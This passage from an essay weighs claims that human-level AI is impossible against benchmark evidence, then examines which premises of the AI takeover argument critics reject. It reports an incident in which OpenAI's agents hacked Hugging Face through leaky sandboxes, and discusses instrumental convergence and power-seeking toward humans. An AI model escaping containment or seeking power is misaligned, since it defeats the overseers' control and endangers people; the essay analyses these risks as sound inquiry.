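Bender and Koller's claim is limited to systems trained on text alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from program code that comes with examples of its inputs and outputs. Unlike Searle, they make a prediction about behaviour: a text-only system will fail any sufficiently sensitive test.

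Bender and Koller tried OpenAI's GPT-2 in the octopus's place. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. It also completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six and ten, and they argued that no pure language model could do such sums. They were wrong, because GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on text and announced the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost without error. They could still say that GPT-3 didn't know what numbers were, but that would no longer be a claim about its behaviour.

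Text may contain more information about the world than they allowed for. Given only a table of distances between towns, a person can draw an accurate map of places they have never seen, though they won't know which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether a model could represent the world in this way, through relations among its internal states that match relations among things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports some support for this idea. The lists of numbers that language models use for words can be matched so closely to those that vision models use for images that the right visual concept can be identified from the text alone.

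However, someone who drew a map using only the distances between towns would not recognise any of the towns on arrival. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether text-only models grasp meaning depends on how meaning is defined. If meaning is only reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, these models lack it unless they acquire that link indirectly. If meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents that thing, they may grasp some of it.

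### Tests with pictures and tools

Many leading models now learn from images as well as text and can operate software tools, so they can't refute Bender and Koller's claim, which concerns systems trained only on text. The octopus could not pick out the object a word refers to or help A improvise a weapon from sticks. Testing these models can show whether pictures supply those abilities.

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on similar abilities. The models were shown more than 1,000 pictures of numbered objects, each with a task, and had to choose which objects to use. When the picture included an ordinary tool for the job, such as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables, OpenAI's o3 was right 93% of the time, and five human participants scored between 92% and 96%. When there was no proper tool and the model had to improvise, for example by turning a screw with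 a coin, o3 scored 49.5% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The humans scored between 82% and 89%. On questions that tested whether the model could tell if a tool was usable, for example when a plunger was cracked, o3 scored 23%, while every human scored at least 90%.

In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) let models request a closer view of any object or part before choosing one that would do the job, such as the serrated edge of a key for cutting the tape on a box. Even the strongest models were right less than 25% of the time. They produced plenty of ideas, but they overlooked objects, didn't examine the important parts or relied on properties that the pictures didn't show. Further training on these skills more than doubled performance in the best case, which suggests that training can at least partly fix the weakness.

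In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI models and a human annotator to choose every tool a job required and put the tools in the right order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 21% of the jobs completely right. The annotator got 38% right overall and 75% on highly familiar jobs. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one annotator and Gemini models helped write and check the answer key. Ma and colleagues contrast these results with the models' success at digital tasks such as booking flights through software.

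Models with access to pictures can often identify an object from a word, but they are much worse than people at working out what else an object could do. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that images may seem to narrow the grounding gap but can't close it, because a system that only represents the world does not experience it. The tests don't support such a strong conclusion. They show a large difference in performance, which training has already reduced in one case.

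### Winning at chess without a mind

A chess program shows the difference between having a mind and having a capability. Suppose Searle sits in his room with the instructions for a program as strong as Deep Blue, in which every position and move is a string of digits. He doesn't know that the digits represent chess, and each move takes him a very long time. But if he follows the instructions correctly, he makes the same moves the computer would and can beat Garry Kasparov.

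Even if Searle's argument is sound, it therefore puts no limit on what a machine can do. It matters to people who define human-level AI as a machine with a humanlike mind, but not to those who define it by performance. Bender and Koller's argument matters under both definitions, because they predict that some machines will perform badly.

Chess does not prove that a machine could do everything else without understanding, because the rules settle what every piece can do and the pieces don't stand for anything outside the game. The octopus in "Climbing towards NLU", which learns language only by intercepting messages, could learn to play chess well by intercepting enough games, but it still couldn't help someone fend off a bear. Only evidence from open-ended tasks can show how far a machine could get without a mind.

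A similar question is whether human-level AI must be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robot might have a dog's level of consciousness without understanding language, so one does not guarantee the other. To show that human-level performance requires consciousness, someone would have to name a task that every unconscious machine must fail. The Chinese room does not provide such a task, because the man in it gives perfect Chinese answers without any experience of understanding them.

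### New situations and aims

The best reason to think that understanding affects performance is that people constantly meet new situations. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, since people always have new things to say. But it might not need to, because a general rule can cover new cases, as it did for the driver who came across a sofa on the motorway. The rule has to be the right one, though. Someone who has learned only that screwdrivers go with screws is stuck without a screwdriver, while someone who knows that a screwdriver works because its thin, rigid edge fits the slot will try a coin. We would expect the models' low scores on improvised tools if they relied too heavily on knowing which tools go with which jobs.

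This is a plausible explanation of current failures, but it doesn't use "understanding" in Searle's sense. People can test whether a system knows how a screwdriver works, and training can improve that knowledge. The Chinese room gives no reason to think a program can't have this kind of understanding, because the man inside would recommend the coin in perfect Chinese. So a critic can't use Searle to show that machines lack understanding and then use the screwdriver to show that they will fail without it, because the two steps rely on different senses of the word.

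Critics also argue that a machine without a mind can have no aims of its own. One critic claimed in a September 2026 column on TechCentral.ie that AI "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind". Searle argues more carefully that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes. By the same reasoning, a chess program doesn't want to win, even if people say it does.

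That may be true of wanting in the full human sense. But a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate and changes course when its opponent does something unexpected. It also pursues intermediate goals that nobody gave it, such as trapping a particular bishop. An opponent who dismissed this because the program has no desires would play worse. If an aim is just a result that a system reliably works towards despite obstacles, a program can have aims without having a mind.

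Such a program may have no aims except those that originally came from its designers, its training or its users. Like Jaeger's point about judging which problems are worth solving, this matters mainly for work in which nobody else sets the task.

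## Barriers that nobody can yet specify

Current AI systems do several things badly, including choosing what to work on. People who hold the unclear-barrier view think these weaknesses show that something is missing, but they often disagree about what it is.

The claim that "something is missing" is too vague for any machine's performance to refute. A critic can make it testable by naming the gap and describing a result that would show it had closed.

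### Five gaps and what would close them

One gap is learning after training. The numbers that training adjusts inside a language model normally stay fixed once people start using it, so the model can keep new information only in its notes and the text of the current conversation. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* describes a game of hangman in which a chatbot had to think of a word without revealing it. The player guessed A, E, I, O, U and Y. The chatbot replied that the word contained none of these letters, ended the game and gave the word as "schmaltziness", which contains three of them. It had probably never chosen a word, because it had nowhere to keep one between turns. A system would close this gap if it could start an unfamiliar office job, improve over six months as much as a good recruit does, and keep its old skills, all without its developers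 retraining it.

Another gap is in knowledge of how the physical world behaves. Models that can name a tool are still much worse than people at improvising one. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing a robot by sending it into a stranger's house to make coffee, but a robot could fail that test just because its hands are clumsy. A fairer test of knowledge would have a person wear a camera and do exactly what the system tells them. The gap would be closed if people completed unfamiliar repairs and household jobs as often with the system's instructions as with an experienced friend's.

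People also seem to learn from far fewer examples than machines do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. But a model that needed all that text to learn English may then need only two or three examples to learn a new puzzle, just as an adult relies on years of experience to pick up a card game in ten minutes. It is therefore more useful to compare how much experience each needs to learn something new to both. A system would close this gap if it learned new games, tools and jargon from as few examples as people need, in fields its developers had not prepared it for.

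Long tasks require reliability because small errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Real systems can find and repair some of their mistakes, so their success also depends heavily on how well they check their work. To match human reliability, a system would have to finish month-long projects as often as competent professionals do, with no more supervision than they need.

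The hardest gap to test is judgement about which research questions are worth asking, since a good question may take years to produce results. A funding body could mix proposals from AI systems and scientists, hide the source of each from reviewers, and fund the ones they preferred. If experts found ten years later that they had learned as much from the AI systems' questions as from the scientists', the gap would be closed.

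### Other routes to human-level AI

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, François Chollet and Andrej Karpathy are among the best-known critics of the claim that language models are close to human level, but none of them argues that human-level AI is impossible.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the main mistake is learning from text. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. The training text of a large language model contains about the same amount of data, but the child's data show objects, movement and space. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed building a world model, a network that learns from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. It would predict a useful summary, such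 as that a falling glass will break, and leave out details nobody can predict, such as where each splinter will land. To plan, the system would predict the outcomes of several courses of action in this summarised form and choose the one that came closest to its goal.

According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, but he has long expected other kinds of machines to surpass people. His estimate of how much visual data a child receives is weaker evidence than it seems, because children who are born blind also learn that cups fall and that people can't walk through walls. The estimate also complicates the claim that people learn from few examples, since a child gets little text but a great deal of other data.

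Marcus blames the uniform design of language models. In a lecture reported by R&D World, he said that predicting sequences from large amounts of data is only one of the things a mind does, and that the systems often make mistakes on things unlike their training data. His favourite AI system is DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules. He also thinks the scaling laws, by which models improve predictably with more data and computing power, can stop holding, as he says Moore's law did for computer chips. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

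Marcus correctly predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people. GPT-6 Astra fits his account less well, but it doesn't show that scale alone is enough. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to both large-scale effort and years of research on several stages of training.

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, complained in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats the remark as a current criticism. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his alternative, which combines deep learning, which recognises patterns quickly, with symbolic reasoning, which works through explicit steps. Such a system would write its own solution to each new problem, as a programmer does. In *Benchmarking Agentic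 Intelligence* (2025), Chollet still maintained that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of data, had "plateaued on true generalization".

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, is the least opposed to the current approach. He has noted that the best models solve complex mathematical problems while failing at some very easy ones. In *AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he listed continual learning among the missing abilities and called the remaining problems difficult but surmountable. Unlike LeCun, who would replace today's models, he expects people to add the missing abilities to them.

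### From barrier to benchmark

Chollet's tests show unusually well what happens when someone turns a suspected barrier into a benchmark, because he designed them to defeat systems that rely on memorised knowledge. Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

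In an announcement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet wrote that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% (OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, in 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and a version using 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a surprising step change and said everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI.

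He and his colleagues released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and o3 scored about 3% on it. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring over 90%, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to achieve it. Scores depend on both finishing levels and using few actions. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1%, and that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose very rapidly. According to Alberto, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's page on the model, and Astra reached 62.7% in September.

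Astra has a second score of 99.9%, which OpenAI used in its publicity. The two scores differ because of the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and its memory between requests. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter harness. Its scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

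OpenAI had already argued in July that the Standard harness understated what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, because they are all tested under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant to whether machines can do the task at all, since a harness is also software and people can use their memories when they play. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too, and by that measure ARC-AGI-3 is still unsolved.

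The result also refuted a prediction by ARC Prize that even when an AI finished a game, it would need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it plays about as efficiently as people do.

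In its notes, Astra invented an algebraic shorthand for the objects and rules in each game. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote small programs to solve mazes and predict how guards would move. Chollet was apparently right that explicit symbols and programs would help. But Astra produced them itself, which weakens the case that engineers must build a separate symbolic part.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI, has a similar history. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives Astra's score as 97.6%. The two scores come from slightly different tests. The original had 50 problems, and the June 2026 version has 43, which Epoch produced after finding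 errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections on that scale make the early scores less trustworthy, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from about 5% to 97.6%.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

Landgrebe and Smith think such histories mostly show that developers have become good at passing benchmarks. They rely on the popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that teaches only to the exam can raise its marks without its pupils knowing more. An AI company can similarly raise its scores by training on the test problems, tuning its models to the scoring method or publishing only its best results.

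Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. Leading models scored about 80%, and companies advertised the results. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that the solutions had been in the training data.

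Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. The audit found flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A score of 80% could therefore be too high or too low, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that it can't establish how well a model programs.

They also point to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to prevent leaks, on which leading models scored only about 23% at its release. They acknowledge that its tasks are longer and harder, so leaks can't explain the whole drop. They do not mention that the 23% reported in the paper introducing the test is for problems from public code, which also weakens the comparison because the code's licences only discourage companies from training on it. The best models scored below 20% on private commercial code, which is better evidence about unfamiliar software but still doesn't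 separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

Landgrebe and Smith's survey also casts doubt on other benchmarks. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting leaks works consistently. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one. Votes may also reward style. In late November 2026, no OpenAI model was in the top ten of the general ranking on Arena, as the site is now called, despite Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026).

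However, this criticism applies to some benchmarks more than others. ARC Prize keeps the games for its official scores unpublished, so a model can't have memorised them, although developers can train it on the public games and others like them. Live Science reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation rather than general intelligence. Optimisation may explain part of the result, but a model that has practised on similar games still has to work out the rules of each new one. FrontierMath is more vulnerable, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, as Epoch has disclosed.

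Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, which came out five weeks before their paper, is evidence against this prediction in its general form. They could reply that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and that the prediction concerns open environments.

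### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on work that no automatic score could measure. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act on its own, had six days to produce a paper, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

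The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the researchers' question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

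The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents stopped after spending less than half of their budget for running the model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

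Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The models were older than Astra, which may do better. The standard was high, since very few well-educated adults could write a paper that NeurIPS would accept, so the results are stronger evidence against claims that AI can replace researchers than against claims that it matches an ordinary adult.

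Still, the researchers had already chosen the agents' research question, and choosing one would have been harder. Benchmarks don't require this kind of judgement either, because somebody has decided in advance what counts as success. Companies can train a model on thousands of problems with known answers, but nobody can quickly score whether an idea deserves another month's work. AI reviewers might eventually be able to. They rejected both papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they might have rejected good papers as well.

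### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, thought that optimism about AI rested on what he called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that the fallacy is to assume that a limited early success is a step on a path to the goal. In his 1965 report, Dreyfus compared AI researchers to someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who gets closer with every branch but reaches the top of the tree long before the moon.

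Self-driving cars illustrate a milder version of the problem, in which progress does continue but the goal is much further away than it looks. Karpathy has said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each additional nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Someone who judged only by the first demonstration would therefore expect the finished car far too early.

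So a rising score does not by itself show that a method will reach human level. The score is better evidence if the method also succeeds at tasks nobody trained it for and keeps improving as the tasks become more like real work. Astra partly meets the first condition because it can learn unfamiliar games. The evidence on the second is mixed, because AI agents in the NeurIPS experiment could do the engineering but could not judge which results were worth pursuing.

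However, the fallacy does not show that AI research is climbing a tree. A critic who makes that comparison needs a reason to think the method has a limit, and critics have often set the limit too low. In 1960 Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A translator has to work out that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would enable a computer to do this, but current language models do it easily.

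The opposite error is to name a new barrier each time machines overcome an old one, while remaining just as confident that a barrier exists. Critics have said that machines could not play chess well, use words in context or do arithmetic after learning only from text. If a critic regarded one of these abilities as a sign of real intelligence until a machine acquired it, and then as a mere trick, its absence was never the reason for the critic's view.

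An organization can replace a test without changing its standard for AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it is consistent in denying that Astra is AGI and in planning harder tests. It also reported that its prediction about action efficiency had failed. Enthusiasts can change the standard too, by lowering it, as Jensen Huang did with his test of a briefly valuable company.

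### What fallen barriers can show

Machines have done several things that people said no machine could do. These successes give good reason to distrust confident statements that AI will never do some task that has a clear score. They are much weaker evidence about tasks without one. People choose benchmark problems partly because the answers are easy to check, which also makes it easier to train a model to solve them. The barriers that became benchmarks are therefore not a fair sample of all barriers, and those that remain may be the hardest.

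When AI overcomes a supposed barrier, belief in a permanent one should fall by an amount that depends on whether the critics' list was complete. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no barrier is permanent and a 50% chance that exactly one of the five gaps described above is, with each gap equally likely. Each gap then has a 10% chance of being permanent. If three of them close, and this was equally likely under all the remaining possibilities, the chance of a permanent barrier falls from 50% to 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

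Now suppose the person thinks there is a 25% chance that the permanent barrier is something nobody has listed, and a 5% chance for each of the five gaps. After the same three gaps close, the chance of a permanent barrier is 35/(35 + 50), or 41%. If the person thinks that a permanent barrier could only be something unlisted, the chance stays at 50%, even if all five gaps close. The numbers are invented, but they show why successes that impress one person may barely change another's mind. No result can refute a belief in an unspecified barrier, and current systems' failures at the five listed tasks can't support it.

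## Which step of the risk argument each side rejects

A permanent barrier to human-level AI would matter for AI risk because the usual argument for a takeover starts from machines that outdo people. It has five premises:

1. People can build AI that is more capable than they are.
2. They will build it.
3. It may pursue aims that nobody intended.
4. People may fail to stop it.
5. If they fail, the result will be catastrophic.

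Together these steps imply a real chance of catastrophe, but not that it will happen. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a bolder version, in which people won't work out how to give AI agents goals compatible with human welfare, so AI ends up controlling the future. That version is easier to attack, because a critic only has to show that things might go well. To reject the version with "may", a critic has to show that at least one step is very unlikely.

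"More capable" can describe a whole population of machines. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) point out in *AI Survival Stories* that the threat may not require superintelligence, because millions of human-level AIs in control of much of the economy and its weapons could end up in a destructive conflict with people.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that "all such doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which might fail. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes this as an example of professional scepticism. Shermer is right that the argument is a chain of steps, but the length of the chain alone doesn't determine its probability. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole chain has a 33% chance. If each has a 20% chance, the whole chain has about a 1 in 3,000 chance.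 Critics therefore have to say which step they doubt and how strongly.

### Three meanings of "nonsense"

Yampolskiy also collected words critics have used for worries about AI, including "comical", "vacuous", "magical thinking" and "nonsense". A person who calls an AI takeover nonsense may mean that the scenario is incoherent, its probability is negligible, or worrying about it now is premature.

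A scenario is incoherent if nobody can describe it without contradiction, like a married bachelor. A TechCentral.ie columnist comes close to making this charge by arguing that AI can't decide anything because it lacks a mind. But the same columnist suggests that AI could help end humanity, through autonomous weapons or by making terrible weapons easier to design, and blames the people involved. The columnist therefore objects to the idea of a machine that decides, while accepting that machines could play a part in a disaster.

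Another reason for calling the scenario incoherent is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. If it is a bundle of separate abilities, "more intelligent than any human" may have no clear meaning. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies by imagining a mind that has the same thoughts as a human but a trillion times faster. Even without a single scale of intelligence, machines could take over if they were better than humans at whatever decided the contest, such as breaking into computers, planning or persuading people.

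People who call the probability negligible accept that the scenario makes sense but dispute how likely it is. It is easy to confuse judging a scenario unlikely with finding it hard to picture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, although biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, says that forecasts of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rely on critical assumptions that nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times piece *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) uses his view to reassure readers. His objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 10%, but it also applies to a confident estimate of almost zero. Vermeer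 and his colleagues examined three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that anyone attempting one would face major constraints, but that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

Those who call worry premature concede the most, since they accept that the danger may become real. Yampolskiy replies that methods for making AI safe may take longer to develop than the AI itself. When work on safety should start depends on how long each will take. If a town expects the sea to overwhelm its wall in 50 years and a new wall takes 40 years to build, it can wait at most 10 years to start building.

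Evidence for one of these objections may not support another. A model's failure at household repairs is some reason to think that worry is premature, but it can't show that the idea of a takeover is incoherent.

### Landgrebe and Smith: no machine, no danger

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. When Smith's university, the University at Buffalo, announced the first edition, it wrote "Not by 2025, not ever!" in response to Elon Musk's 2020 warning that AI would surpass human intelligence and become an "immortal dictator".

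Skeptics of human-level AI object mainly to the premise that people can build it. If they are right, their objection is more complete than any other critic's, because the argument as stated fails at the start and questions about what goals the machine would have or who could switch it off don't arise.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the premise about aims. In their reply to Søgaard, they claim that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model these mathematically either. This second objection is weaker, because a dangerous machine wouldn't need a will, just as a chess program doesn't. It would only have to keep working towards a result that people didn't want.

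So the conclusion that there is nothing to fear relies almost entirely on the claim about what people can build. It also relies on an assumption implicit in the book's subtitle, that only a machine with the full range of human abilities could be so dangerous.

### LeCun: possible but controllable

Yann LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not through language models. He nevertheless says in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His reasons concern the machines' aims and people's ability to control them.

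On aims, LeCun thinks the urge to dominate comes from biology and doesn't follow from intelligence, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. This is plausible, since many brilliant people don't seek power. The usual reply is that a machine might seek power without any such urge, because power is useful for almost every goal. A machine that wanted only to prove theorems would still need computers and electricity, and it couldn't continue if somebody switched it off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

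Cappelen and colleagues use instrumental convergence to argue that powerful AI would come into conflict with people over resources and control. Rory Svarc objects that such conflict may not lead to humanity's destruction. Companies, for example, compete fiercely for land and customers but seldom try to kill their rivals. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter vastly more powerful machines the way the law deters companies. They add that they are considering thousands of years, over which they think even nation states pose a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe. Their reply makes conflict harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how likely that conflict would be to end with a machine destroying people.

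On control, LeCun points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls such incidents "totally preventable".

LeCun may well be right about the cause, but a preventable failure is still a reason for concern. OpenAI did not prevent this one, and the premise he rejects is only that people may fail. He himself says that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which is a reason to expect more failures until they learn.

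LeCun also expects plenty of warning. He thinks AI will reach the level of a rat, then a dog, before it reaches the level of a human. In Seoul in October 2026, he said AI develops gradually in several fields, so an AI with superpowers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to the Korean outlet inews24. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes similar reasoning as the checkpoints argument, which holds that a dangerous AI would have to pass many points where people could notice the problem and intervene.

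Gradual progress would help by providing checkpoints, but machines' abilities don't all advance together from a rat's level to a human's. Current models can solve research problems in mathematics but are still bad at improvising a screwdriver. A system could therefore become dangerous at hacking while still being worse than a dog at finding its way around a house. Checkpoints also help only if people use them. If a system looks safe, its developers have a reason to build a more powerful one, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that this cycle would keep repeating.

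LeCun added in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Airliners became very safe partly because investigators studied earlier crashes. Developers can learn from most AI accidents in the same way, but not from a takeover, which is permanent by definition.

LeCun calls AI takeover science fiction, but his reasons mostly describe work that engineers have to do well. If they do it well, he may be right that the danger is tiny. Unlike the reassurance Landgrebe and Smith offer, his depends on how people behave.

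### Jordan, Denning and Marcus

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is sceptical about superintelligence. When Cerf (2026) suggested in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that he thought the concept absurd, Jordan answered, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term."

Jordan criticizes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and thinks AI could well cause human extinction. By Jordan's account, Hinton argues that researchers have understood how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and can make many copies, and that pooling what the copies learn would lead to exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He has a strong case against the first, since nobody can model even a roundworm's brain well. But developers already train large models by running many copies at once and combining what they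 learn, so his dismissal of every step goes too far.

Peter Denning thinks that human-level AI is impossible but still fears machine intelligence. According to Inc. Russia, he expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence of their own. It would fall short of general human intelligence but could cause people serious problems, and he considers this a more real threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

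Denning is pessimistic about building human-level AI because he thinks machines can't acquire the tacit knowledge behind human words and customs. He fears lesser machines for the same reason, since machines that lack this knowledge may never be reliably aligned with human intentions. An assistant that doesn't grasp what everyone takes for granted may carry out an order in a way nobody wanted. So Denning rejects the premise about capability but gives an independent argument for the premise about unintended aims.

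The barrier that reassures Landgrebe and Smith therefore worries Denning. But machines without human tacit knowledge might still become very capable in other ways, so Denning needs a further reason to think that they would cause only serious problems and never a catastrophe.

Gary Marcus accepts more of the risk argument than his headlines suggest. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that viewers of Coxon's television interviews could stop worrying about that scenario.

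Marcus writes that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually, and that he doesn't believe they are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". His main objection is to the last premise. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to wipe people out, somebody would have to explain how it would kill every one of them. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and that those who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work.

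Marcus's objection is a strong one against extinction by 2030. Eight billion people live in almost every climate, some of them on remote islands, and killing the last few thousand might be far harder than killing the first billion. But a takeover could be catastrophic without killing everyone. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if its population collapses for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Marcus's objection has little bearing on those outcomes, especially after the date when he expects superintelligence.

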